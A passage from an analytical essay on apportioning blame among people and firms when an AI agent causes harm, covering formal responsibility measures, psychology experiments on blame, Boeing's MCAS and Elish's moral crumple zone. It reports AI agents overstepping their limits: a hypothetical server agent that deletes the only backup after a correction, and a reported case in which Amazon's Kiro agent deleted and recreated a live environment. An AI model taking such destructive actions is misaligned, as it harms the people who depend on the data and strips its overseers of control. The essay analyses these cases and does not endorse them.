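Boeing's responsibility is harder to assess than the headlines suggest. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the company assumed a crew would deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds, and that its simulator tests never covered repeated MCAS activation. But GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports that investigators found the assumptions about crews, though wrong, to be consistent with industry guidelines. This partly excuses Boeing and is a reason to criticise the guidelines. It is a weaker excuse for leaving MCAS out of the manuals, since a company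 that relies on pilots to respond quickly should tell them what they may have to respond to. The committee's chairman went further than his report, telling journalists that "everything points back to the manufacturer" (The Phnom Penh Post).

The pilots had the means to stop MCAS but not the knowledge, so the control condition was much easier to meet than the knowledge condition. The same gap appears in the test for meaningful human control. To meet its tracing condition, the person who understands the system must also be able to act, or must have passed the understanding on to someone who can. A lenient reading might require only that somebody at Boeing understood how MCAS worked, but that can't be right when the pilots didn't know the system existed.

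Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never trims further than the pilots can override with the control column. Under a similar rule, once a person had corrected the server agent, it would have to stop and ask before choosing another target. The redesign shows that a safer system was possible, but not that Boeing should have seen the need for it before the crash. The missing alert is better evidence of fault, because Boeing had already examined that defect and decided that fixing it could wait.

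## Putting numbers on each party's share

Suppose the company wants to divide the cost of the lost backup among the people and firms that contributed to the loss. It may know that several of them were at fault but not how much each should pay. Computer scientists have proposed formulas for how close a person's act came to deciding an outcome, and for how much a better choice would have lowered the risk. Engineers have proposed another for how much of a joint result the human determines. Because the formulas measure different things, the same person can score high on one and low on another.

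### How close an act came to being decisive

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before her act decided the outcome. Someone whose act wasn't a cause scores 0. In an election won 6–5, each voter for the winner scores 1, because any one of them could have changed the result by switching sides. If the vote was 11–0, five others would have had to switch before a single voter's choice decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

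Suppose the supervisor and the administrator both watch the agent delete the backup, and neither presses stop. If one press would have been enough to stop it, k is 0 and each scores 1. If the agent stops only when both press, each person's press would have mattered only if the other had pressed too, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

The scores don't have to add up to 1. They total 2 when either button would have worked and 11/6 in the unanimous election, so the company can't read them as shares of a bill. It could divide each score by the total, but that would lose information, because the two overseers would each get half whether the agent needed one press or two.

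In the original server case, the measure hardly distinguishes between the parties. The backup would have survived if the supervisor had stayed and pressed stop, if the technician had limited the agent's account, or if the developer had made deletions wait for confirmation, so each of them scores 1. The supervisor's correction also scores 1, although it saved the customer records. The scores are for causal responsibility, not blame, and Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

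The measure also ignores how much each person contributed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a score of 1/2 and propose weighting the scores by load. But by their definition each should score 1, since removing either load would have kept the porch up. Weighting wouldn't change that, because it only matters when k is more than 0. Still, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) says the measure matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

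*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, which can produce shares that add up to 1. If people join a group one at a time, each person's share is the fraction of possible orders in which their arrival gives the group the power to prevent the outcome. Suppose the server agent stops only if a manager releases a code and either the supervisor or the administrator enters it, and nobody does anything. All three score 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, although the manager is indispensable and the other two could replace each other. Of the six possible orders, the manager's arrival gives the group the power to stop the agent in four, and the supervisor's and the administrator's in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These are shares of the power to prevent the loss, so the company would still need a reason to charge people in proportion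 to them.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which accounts for what a person knew. It is the person's expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Now suppose the supervisor expects the administrator to do nothing and thinks the agent is equally likely to need one press or two. Her degree of blame for not pressing is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

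### How much a better choice would have helped

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did with what else she could have done. For each alternative, they take the drop in the probability of the bad outcome and discount it if the alternative would have cost her more:

degree of blameworthiness = drop in probability × (N − extra cost) / N

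The cost can be time, effort or danger. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. The person's overall score is her highest score against any alternative. The discount explains why few people would blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life.

The table applies the formula to the supervisor's decision to leave at 14:00, using invented figures and an N of 100.

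| Option at 14:00 | Chance of losing the backup | Extra cost | Score for leaving instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.20 | 0 | |
| Stand watch | 0.05 | 10 | 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135 |
| Stop the task | 0.01 | 40 | 0.19 × 0.60 = 0.114 |

Her degree of blameworthiness is 0.135, and she is at fault mainly for not watching. Stopping would have been safer, but the company needed the space soon, and avoiding delay mattered more than the extra safety.

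That changes if she could have paused the agent and restarted it after her meeting without missing any deadline, because stopping might then have cost only 5. The comparison with stopping gives 0.19 × 0.95 = 0.1805, and her main fault is that she didn't press the button. This holds as long as the cost of stopping is below about 29. The formula is useful here because it shows that the deadline is the disputed fact that matters most, so the company and the supervisor should focus on it rather than on her attention span.

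Her attention does matter, though. The experiments on oversight suggest that watchers miss a good deal. If watching would have left a 0.10 chance of loss, her score for not watching is only 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, less than the 0.114 for not stopping. The scores also depend on N. If a judge sets it at 200, they become 0.1425 for not watching and 0.152 for not stopping. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective, so two judges who agree on every fact could still disagree about what she should have done.

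The formula doesn't include how bad the outcome is. Losing the only backup and losing a spare copy get the same score if the probabilities and costs are the same. A judge could use a larger N when more is at stake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for this, since they expect N to depend on the situation.

A judge must also decide whose probabilities to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue against always using the person's own, because a driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely. They would judge a doctor, for example, by the probabilities he should have had if he had read the warnings about a drug. If the supervisor's screen showed that the archives held far less than the agent needed, a careful overseer might have put the chance of loss after leaving at 0.60. With the other figures unchanged, the score for not watching rises to 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495, even if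 she never looked at the screen.

Her score for leaving a risky agent running and losing a backup is only 0.135 because leaving would have been harmless four times out of five. Once the backup is gone, a judge can also ask how likely it is that her leaving made the difference. If watching would never have caused a loss that leaving avoided, the answer is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. Chockler and Halpern reason similarly about a farmer whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of a cold from 20% to 30%. If a cold costs $300, the added risk is worth $30 beforehand. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying caused it, so the damage would be $100. The company shouldn't quote the 0.75 as a measure of her fault, because it is the probability that her leaving caused the loss and doesn't measure the quality of her choice, as the 0.135 does.

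Individual scores can also be low even when the group as a whole has failed. If both overseers have to press stop and each has good reason to think the other won't, each scores close to 0, because pressing alone would have changed nothing. Together they could have saved the backup, so the pair scores close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem among fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measure could help divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the method to further research.

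### How much of the result the human determines

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of a joint result remains uncertain to someone who knows everything the machine contributed. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain:

human responsibility = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

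Z is what the human and the machine end up doing, Y is what the machine detected and recommended, and H is entropy. The human scores 0 if the machine's contribution fully determines the result, and 1 if it makes no difference.

Suppose an alarm sounds in half of an agent's runs, and the supervisor decides each time whether to stop the run. If she stops the run when the alarm sounds and only then, anyone who hears the alarm can predict her decision, and she scores 0. If she follows the alarm nine times out of ten, she still stops half the runs, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know whether the alarm sounded, the remaining uncertainty about her decision is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so her score is 0.47. If she follows the alarm 99 times out of 100, her score falls to 0.08.

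The formula doesn't measure whether the supervisor's decisions are right. A supervisor who overrides the alarm at random scores the same 0.47 as one who overrides it only when it is wrong. A supervisor who never stops a run gets no score, because H(Z) is 0 and the formula would divide by zero. This makes the formula awkward to apply to standing watch, where an overseer may have good reason to do nothing for months.

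If the human chooses rationally and wants the same things as the machine's designers, her score falls as the machine gets better than she is at recognising danger. In Douer and Meyer's example of an automated weapon, her score drops below 20% once the machine's detection ability is more than double hers. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop doesn't ensure that she contributes much. Her score in this example is also the same whether she has to approve each action or can only veto it. But the model leaves out time, which matters a great deal in the server case. While the supervisor is at a meeting, a deletion that needs her approval has to wait, but one that she can only veto goes ahead.

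Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts and whether they can judge their own contribution. Sixty students played factory inspectors who decided from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed an automatic system's verdict. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one, and all used both an accurate and a less accurate light. In another experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two accurate lights, one of which was set to miss fewer defects and so raised many more false alarms. Participants rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

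| Task | Light | Predicted score | Measured score | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard, other experiment | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard, other experiment | Accurate, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The ratings closely matched the pattern of the measured scores, with a correlation of 0.943. But that correlation is based on only six averages, which don't show how far individuals misjudged themselves. The ratings also depended more on how good the light seemed than on what the participants had contributed. The questions were about contribution, such as whether a participant could have done as well without the light, rather than blame.

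Students departed most from the model when they had the hard task and an accurate light whose priorities matched their own. They should have left nearly everything to the light, but often relied on their own judgement. In the larger experiment, they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. A high score can therefore mean that someone interfered too much, so a judge shouldn't treat it as evidence of good oversight.

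The entropy formula needs a record of many similar runs, so it can't measure the supervisor's responsibility for one deletion. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two substitutes for single events. One estimates how much of a person's belief came from her own observations and how much from the machine. The other scores how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. They mention the Swiss bank UBS, whose chief executive resigned after the bank ignored a warning from its systems and lost over $2 billion to an unauthorised trader. Ignoring a warning may be reasonable if most warnings are false, and the second score tries to account for this.

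The formula divides e^U for the chosen action by e^U for the best one, where U is expected utility, so the best action scores 1. Suppose losing the backup counts as 100 on the same scale as the supervisor's costs. Leaving then has an expected cost of 20, watching 15 and stopping 41. Leaving is worse than watching by 5, so it scores e^−5, or about 0.007, which makes it look almost indefensible. If the judge measures every cost in units ten times larger, the difference is 0.5 and the score is 0.61. The supervisor's conduct is the same in both cases, so anyone using this formula has to justify the unit first.

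### Scoring a sequence of decisions

Recent work tries to attribute an outcome to particular decisions in an AI agent's run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that rerun the agent with one event removed or replaced. The event's contribution is the value of the original run minus the value of the altered one. Similar reruns could test the wording of a correction.

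An investigator could score the whole 13:58 correction by comparing reruns with and without it. Suppose that in 20 reruns with the message, the customer records always survive and the backup survives twice. In 20 reruns without it, the agent always deletes the customer records, and the backup survives 19 times. If the investigator counts only the backup, the correction contributes 0.10 − 0.95 = −0.85 and looks like a serious mistake. If the backup is worth 1 and the customer records 5, the correction contributes 5.10 − 0.95 = 4.15. Counting only the backup would therefore be misleading, because the supervisor's message was plainly better than silence.

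Judging whether she did enough also requires comparing her message with something else she could have done, rather than with silence. The paper describes a method, CausalFlow, that replaces a step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the failure becomes a success. The investigator could use it to replace her message with a press of the stop button. Another method, CAR, uses Shapley values to find events that duplicate each other's effect or matter only in combination. It could show, for example, that the agent's broad permission did harm only when the archives were too small.

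Other researchers use logic instead of reruns. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) models a decision process as a tree and holds a person responsible for an outcome if they had a strategy to prevent it at some point on the path actually taken. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) explicitly requires that the strategy work whatever the others do. By this definition, the supervisor is responsible if pressing stop at 13:58 would certainly have saved the backup, even though she had no control at 14:20.

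But requiring a guarantee is too strict for real agents. In the invented figures, stopping the task still left a 0.01 chance of loss, so the supervisor had no strategy that guaranteed prevention and counts as not responsible at all. Under this definition, it makes no difference that standing watch would have cut the risk from 0.20 to 0.05. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to systems that involve chance. It also analyses how agents should act if they know how responsibility will be attributed, for instance when a faster journey brings a higher risk of being penalised for a collision. A company's rules raise the same issue, because fear of blame can discourage employees from correcting an agent.

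The order of decisions can determine whether anyone is responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* makes this point with two factories, and it also applies to the two overseers who must both press stop. If they decide at the same moment, neither can guarantee alone that the backup is saved, so nobody is responsible under the strict definition, although Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each 1/2. If the administrator decides first and the supervisor can see his choice, she is responsible when he presses and she doesn't, because she could have guaranteed that the backup was saved. If he doesn't press, neither is responsible, because her press would have achieved nothing and he couldn't be sure she would press. In that case a judge might look instead at whoever decided that stopping the agent should take two people.

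### What the judge has to supply

All these scores depend on the causal model, which describes what could have been different and how those things affect one another. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, the two throws count equally and each person scores 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy scores 0, and Suzy scores 1 or 1/2 depending on which hypothetical situations the modeller allows. In the server case, Billy's counterpart could be an old clean-up script that would have deleted the backup at 15:00 anyway. A model without times would give the script the same score as the agent. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition that takes account of what is normal, but somebody still has to decide whether it is normal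 to let an agent delete anything on a server.

Setting the costs also requires deciding whose interests count. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base the costs on the person's own preferences. If the supervisor is terrified of annoying her manager, the formula counts missing the meeting as a high cost and lowers her score. A judge, however, may think that an employee responsible for customer data should put up with an annoyed manager.

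The formulas contain no standard of care either. Suppose the supervisor had stayed and watched attentively but still missed the deletion. Stopping the task would have lowered the risk from 0.05 to 0.01 at an extra cost of 30, so she scores 0.04 × 0.70 = 0.028. Most people would say she had done enough, yet the formula gives some blame to anyone who could have lowered the risk a little at an acceptable cost. It also gives the same score, 0.135, to a supervisor whose employer told her to stay until the agent finished and to one whose employer said she could leave after a correction. Whether either score amounts to a fault depends on what care the supervisor owed, and a jury that divides fault into percentages has to decide that before the numbers mean much.

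## How observers assign blame, and where they go wrong

Most people who hear about the server case will judge the supervisor before asking what she owed or could have prevented. Psychologists study such first reactions with vignettes, which are short invented stories. They give different groups of people versions that differ in one detail and ask them to rate who is to blame. The ratings can't show who deserves blame, but if they change with a detail that shouldn't matter, a judge who shares the intuition behind them has reason to distrust that intuition.

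### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people in the US about a car with two drivers. One steers, and the other monitors and can override the first. Either can be a human or a machine. In every story, the car kills a pedestrian. In a wrong intervention, the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into the pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the first driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second fails to swerve away.

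In the first of five experiments, 786 people rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100. After a wrong intervention, the driver who swerved scored about 64 points higher than the driver who had done nothing wrong, and whether that driver was the human or the machine made no reliable difference. After a missed intervention, when both drivers had erred, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine.

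This gap seems to come from leniency towards the machine rather than harshness towards the human. The machine scored 68 when machines held both roles, 57 when it steered and a human monitored, and 53 when a human steered and it monitored. Its conduct was the same each time, so the presence of a human was enough to lower its score.

The gap was much smaller in some of the later experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra points for the human when both err |
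|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| Two-driver cars, in a comparison with one-driver cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Story presented as a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Newspaper article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues warn that juries may let car makers off too lightly. The effect is consistent enough in direction to take the warning seriously, but the best sample produced the smallest gap, 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, which would seldom change a verdict.

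*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in office work. In the study's stories, a two-member team at a bank makes a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants, and nothing shows which member caused it. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human. They did so even when they imagined being that human.

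The differences ranged from 0.24 to 0.71 in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The researchers didn't register their plans in advance, and all four studies involved bank loans, so the larger figures in particular need confirmation elsewhere.

People don't always blame the human more. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. Awad and colleagues found otherwise, probably because the two drivers in their study shared control of one car. In the third study, more blame for one party went with less blame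 for the other, as if the total were fixed.

### A stop button that could not have helped

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) report in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people also blame an operator more if she had some way of taking over, even if she lacked the time or ability to use it.

In one experiment described in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerves into another car and badly injures both drivers. In half of the stories, the car has a manual mode that the owner has chosen not to use. Participants who read that version condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable, although they still thought the manufacturer more liable than the owner. The pattern was the same for a surgical robot, an AI system reading X-rays and a program that picked shares for a widow.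 Some of the extra blame in the car story may have been for choosing the autonomous mode, which would be odd, since the story described the car as safer than human drivers.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, examined the driver's ability more directly. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and gave each person one of five stories. In every story, a partly automated car drives well for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and alerts the driver to take over at once. The driver doesn't take over, and the car crashes. The driver has been paying full attention in one story and has been distracted in the other four, either briefly or for longer, and either by choice (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or because their mind wandered.

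Participants understood that distraction made the driver less aware of the road and less able to take over. But their ratings of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. Distraction raised the driver's responsibility rating by roughly 10 points out of 100, and participants held a driver whose mind had wandered no less responsible than one who had chosen to read. They rated the car about 65 points lower than the driver and the manufacturer about 56 points lower, and they didn't rate either as more responsible when the driver was less able to act.

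The study has weaknesses. Nobody told the participants that the crash was unavoidable, so some may have thought that even a distracted driver had a fair chance of avoiding it. The published text says the long daydream lasted "a few seconds", which may be why length seemed not to matter. Of the 250 participants, 201 had rarely or never driven such a car. Still, the basic finding is a problem for anyone who trusts first impressions, because control is supposed to be a condition of blame, and the participants' own estimates of control made no difference to how much blame they assigned.

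*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, found that when an AI system misclassified something in a high-risk decision, the blame each party received depended on how far people thought it was obliged and able to prevent the mistake. People can evidently take ability into account, but they don't do so reliably.

### Perceived causes and imagined alternatives

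Arnestad and colleagues propose two explanations for the effect of a manual mode. The first is perceived causation, in which observers see a person who could have taken control as more of a cause of the accident. The second is counterfactual thinking, or imagining how things would have gone if that person had acted differently. If the supervisor had a stop button, observers can easily picture her pressing it. If she had none, they have to picture a different system, which brings the developer to mind instead.

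To test these explanations, the researchers gave 454 Americans a story in which an autonomous car injures a child. The car either had a manual mode or didn't, and its software was either as likely as a human to make a mistake or less likely. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the person as more of a cause of the injury and were more inclined to think the person could have prevented it. Both judgments were associated with blaming the person more. The manual mode increased blame for the person even when the software was less likely than a human to make a mistake.

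This is what one would expect if both explanations were right, but it doesn't prove them. The researchers measured these two beliefs but didn't vary them separately, so the blame may have come first. Someone already annoyed with the owner may call him a cause to justify the annoyance. A stricter test would keep the manual mode and change only how useful it was, for instance by saying in half the stories that switching over takes ten seconds and the accident took two.

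A judge also has to imagine alternatives to decide whether the supervisor could have prevented the loss. Doing so misleads when the imagined action wasn't available, or when the person imagining it knows more than the supervisor did. Observers can easily picture her stopping the agent at 14:20 because they already know that the next command will delete the backup.

Nyilasy and colleagues offer perceived autonomy as a third explanation. Participants thought the AI system had less freedom to decide than a human colleague would have, and this statistically accounted for the shift of responsibility to the human. Neither how much of a mind they thought the AI system had nor any threat to their own sense of worth accounted for the shift.

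### How much the agent decided for itself

If perceived autonomy matters, people should blame the user less when the agent decides more. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested this with about 160 people. Three groups read different versions of a story in which an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. The versions differed in who had decided what.

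| Version | Blame for the user (0–100) | Blame for the AI system (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders it to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks it to make money, and it selects hacking | 50 | 74 |
| It selects both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Observers' blame depended on whether the user had ordered the harmful method. If she hadn't, it made almost no difference whether she had set the goal. The supervisor asked for space and the agent found the backup by itself, so her case belongs in the middle row, where observers put more of the blame on the system. Her position is worse than that of the user in that row in one respect, because she had already seen her agent pick a harmful target.

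Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack. The human scored about 94 for that decision, compared with 74 for the AI system in the original story. For making the harmless request, a human scored about 50 and an AI system about 26. People can therefore judge humans more strictly than AI systems for the same act and still blame an AI system more than its user, because the system in the original story did something much worse than the user did.

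Two further results should worry a judge. In one version, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, and said that the user had left the system unsupervised. Blame for the user fell, while ratings of the AI system hardly changed. Leaving the system unsupervised should, if anything, have increased blame for the user, but because both details changed together, its separate effect is unknown. In another version, they described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although she had done the same thing. An expert witness who explains the server agent's architecture in detail might therefore help the supervisor without saying anything about her.

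People hold even a very modest AI system partly responsible. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to rate the responsibility of a driver and the car's AI assistant on a scale from −100 to 100. The assistant only gave warnings, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. In stories that ended in a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points lower when the assistant was active than when it was inactive (d = 0.54), and the assistant 47 points higher (d = 0.95). Yet they described the assistant as a tool throughout.

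In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the assistant with an ordinary device that used no AI. This time, people did not hold the device more responsible when it was active. They still rated the driver 17 points lower on average when the device was active, though the main analysis didn't find this difference reliable. The AI label therefore clearly changed how people judged the device, but its effect on how they judged the driver is less clear. An active AI assistant also scored 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the car crashed, so people gave it much more credit than blame.

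### When machines get more blame than people

Some experiments seem to contradict the finding that people blame machines less than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people in one study and 317 in another read about crashes caused by a driver's mistake. The driver was a human for some participants and a machine for others. Overall, participants blamed the machine more for the same mistakes, but this difference was small compared with the effect of the situation's complexity. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations and about 47 in complex ones.

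*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports the same preference in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, people blamed the human driver much more, and a follow-up attributed this to how much more easily a human could have foreseen the incident. This suggests that observers judge each driver against what they think such a driver can do, rather than always holding machines to a higher standard. Their expectations may be wrong. Observers will blame the developer too much if they believe that software never overlooks a file, and the supervisor too much if they believe that any attentive person would spot a bad command.

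These results are compatible with those of Awad and colleagues, because Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driving alone with a human driving alone. In the experiments on shared control, a fully automated car scored 76. Its score dropped to 60 when a human monitored it, and to 49 when a human steered and the machine only monitored. A company whose agent works unsupervised can expect plenty of blame when something goes wrong, and less if a person monitors the agent, even if that person can do little to intervene.

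### What nobody has tested

The closest match to the server case is a conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), which varies the kind of oversight. An AI system in a hospital wrongly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, with 260 people, a nurse either had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two cases. Their ratings of the nurse with no control were presumably lower, and differed from those in both other cases by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect.

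Observers may fail to distinguish a supervisor who must approve each deletion from one who only watches, although the difference matters a good deal once the supervisor is called away.

The other experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it didn't, participants blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, though the effects were modest, explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board. The nurse's rating didn't change, so participants didn't see the bad design as an excuse for the person who had to operate the system.

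No published experiment seems to have varied how long a person intervenes or whether she hands the work back afterwards. Awad and colleagues studied cases where the second driver intervenes wrongly and makes things worse, and cases where the second driver fails to intervene. In this case, the supervisor intervened correctly and the harm came later. Existing results support opposite predictions about how much people would blame her. Her correction makes it easier to imagine her stopping the agent, which should increase blame, but it also shows her following the norm that an overseer should act on a mistake, which should reduce it.

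This could be tested fairly cheaply with four groups, each reading a version of the server case in which the human takes over, corrects the agent once and leaves, corrects it once and keeps watching, or corrects it repeatedly. Nyilasy and colleagues calculated that they needed 130 people per group to detect a small-to-moderate effect, so about 520 participants should be enough. Until someone runs this study, a judge has no evidence on whether a brief correction makes observers too harsh or too lenient.

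### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system that the operator only partly controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that buckles in a collision to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts concentrated on the operators' errors, even though a valve had stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed.

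The experiments support part of this idea. A manual mode increases the person's blame and reduces the manufacturer's, and people blame the machine less when a human driver is present. But contrary to what Elish's term suggests, the operator often doesn't take most of the blame. Participants in the manual-mode studies still held the manufacturer more liable than the car's owner. Those who read about the bank hacking saw the developer as a major cause, and those who read about the hospital were willing to blame its board. It would be more accurate to say that a human operator reduces the company's blame by an amount that varies a lot from case to case.

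Amazon's account of a cloud outage is a useful test outside the laboratory. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud business the previous December had lasted 13 hours, and that engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a live system. The agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon publicly replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. Amazon also said that the outage had affected only one service, a cost-tracking tool, in one region.

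"User error" fits Elish's description well because it directs attention to the person nearest the agent and away from a product that Amazon sells. Amazon was the developer, the deployer and the operator's employer, so it had an obvious interest in which of these roles people noticed.

Although the label blamed a user, the explanation behind it mostly described a failure by Amazon as an organisation. Excessive permissions are usually the deployer's fault, since an engineer doesn't normally decide how much access the company gives her. Amazon said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which is a change to company procedures rather than a reprimand for one careless person. It also didn't publicly name the engineer.

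The claim that any tool could have caused the outage is also incomplete. An ordinary script with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but only if someone had written that instruction. If the newspaper's account is right, the agent selected the deletion itself. The permissions and the agent's selection were both causes, just as the broad access and the search for space were in the server case. Judging the engineer would require knowing whether she approved that particular deletion and how the request on her screen was worded. Neither account settles this, and both come from people with something at stake.

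### Whether blaming the operator can be right

An obvious reply to Elish is that operators sometimes deserve the blame. A person who accepts the job of watching a machine and then doesn't watch it has failed at that job. Many participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues reasoned this way, writing that drivers were supposed to supervise, had chosen to use such a car, and should have known from the manual what the car required of them.

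The reply is a good one when the person had a real duty and could have fulfilled it. It applies to a driver who decides to read the news, to the safety driver in Tempe, who was watching a video, and to the supervisor if she had been told to stay and left because she was bored. In such cases, calling the person a "crumple zone" can mislead by making someone who made a bad choice look like a victim of the system.

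But giving someone a duty to watch doesn't make them able to take over in half a second or stay alert for hours. Participants blamed the driver whose mind had wandered as much as the one who had chosen to read, although people have far less control over mind-wandering. If people can't do what the duty requires, whoever imposed it is largely at fault.

Even when the operator deserves all the blame she gets, that is little reason to blame the developer less. A partial exception is that a developer selling an agent for supervised use may be entitled to count on some supervision, which makes its conduct better than if it sold the same agent to run alone. This holds only if the developer had good grounds to think the supervision would work. It doesn't apply to a developer that knows people approve dangerous commands and relies on their approval anyway.

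### Checks a judge can apply

The following checks are meant to correct the errors that appear in the experiments. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do, but each takes only a few minutes.

1. Judge the decision before looking at the outcome. Give a colleague the server log up to 14:00, with nothing after it, and ask whether the supervisor may leave. If the colleague says yes without hesitation, the later loss is probably colouring the judge's own view of her.

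2. Take away the stop button. If she couldn't have used it in time, the verdict on her should be the same as if she had never had one. If the verdict changes, the judge is blaming her for a control that existed only on paper.

3. Replace the agent with a human assistant who has the same permissions and does the same things. If the supervisor now seems less to blame, look for the reason. It might be a sound one, for example that an assistant would have asked before deleting the only backup, and she knew that the agent might not. A vague sense that people ought to keep an eye on machines isn't enough.

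4. Judge each party as if the others had behaved perfectly. Suppose the supervisor had stayed and stopped the agent at 14:19. The company's decision to let it delete anything on the server would have been just as careless. Then suppose the company had trained her well and told her to stay, and ask how her departure looks.

5. Describe the agent in one sentence, and then describe all of its components. The longer description should change the verdict on the supervisor only if it reveals something about what she knew or could do.

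6. Complete every "she should have" with a time, a sign that she could have seen, and an action open to her. "She should have been more careful" fails this check. "At 14:00 the screen showed that the archives were too small, and she could have pressed stop" passes it, if the screen did show that.

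## What courts and statutes decide

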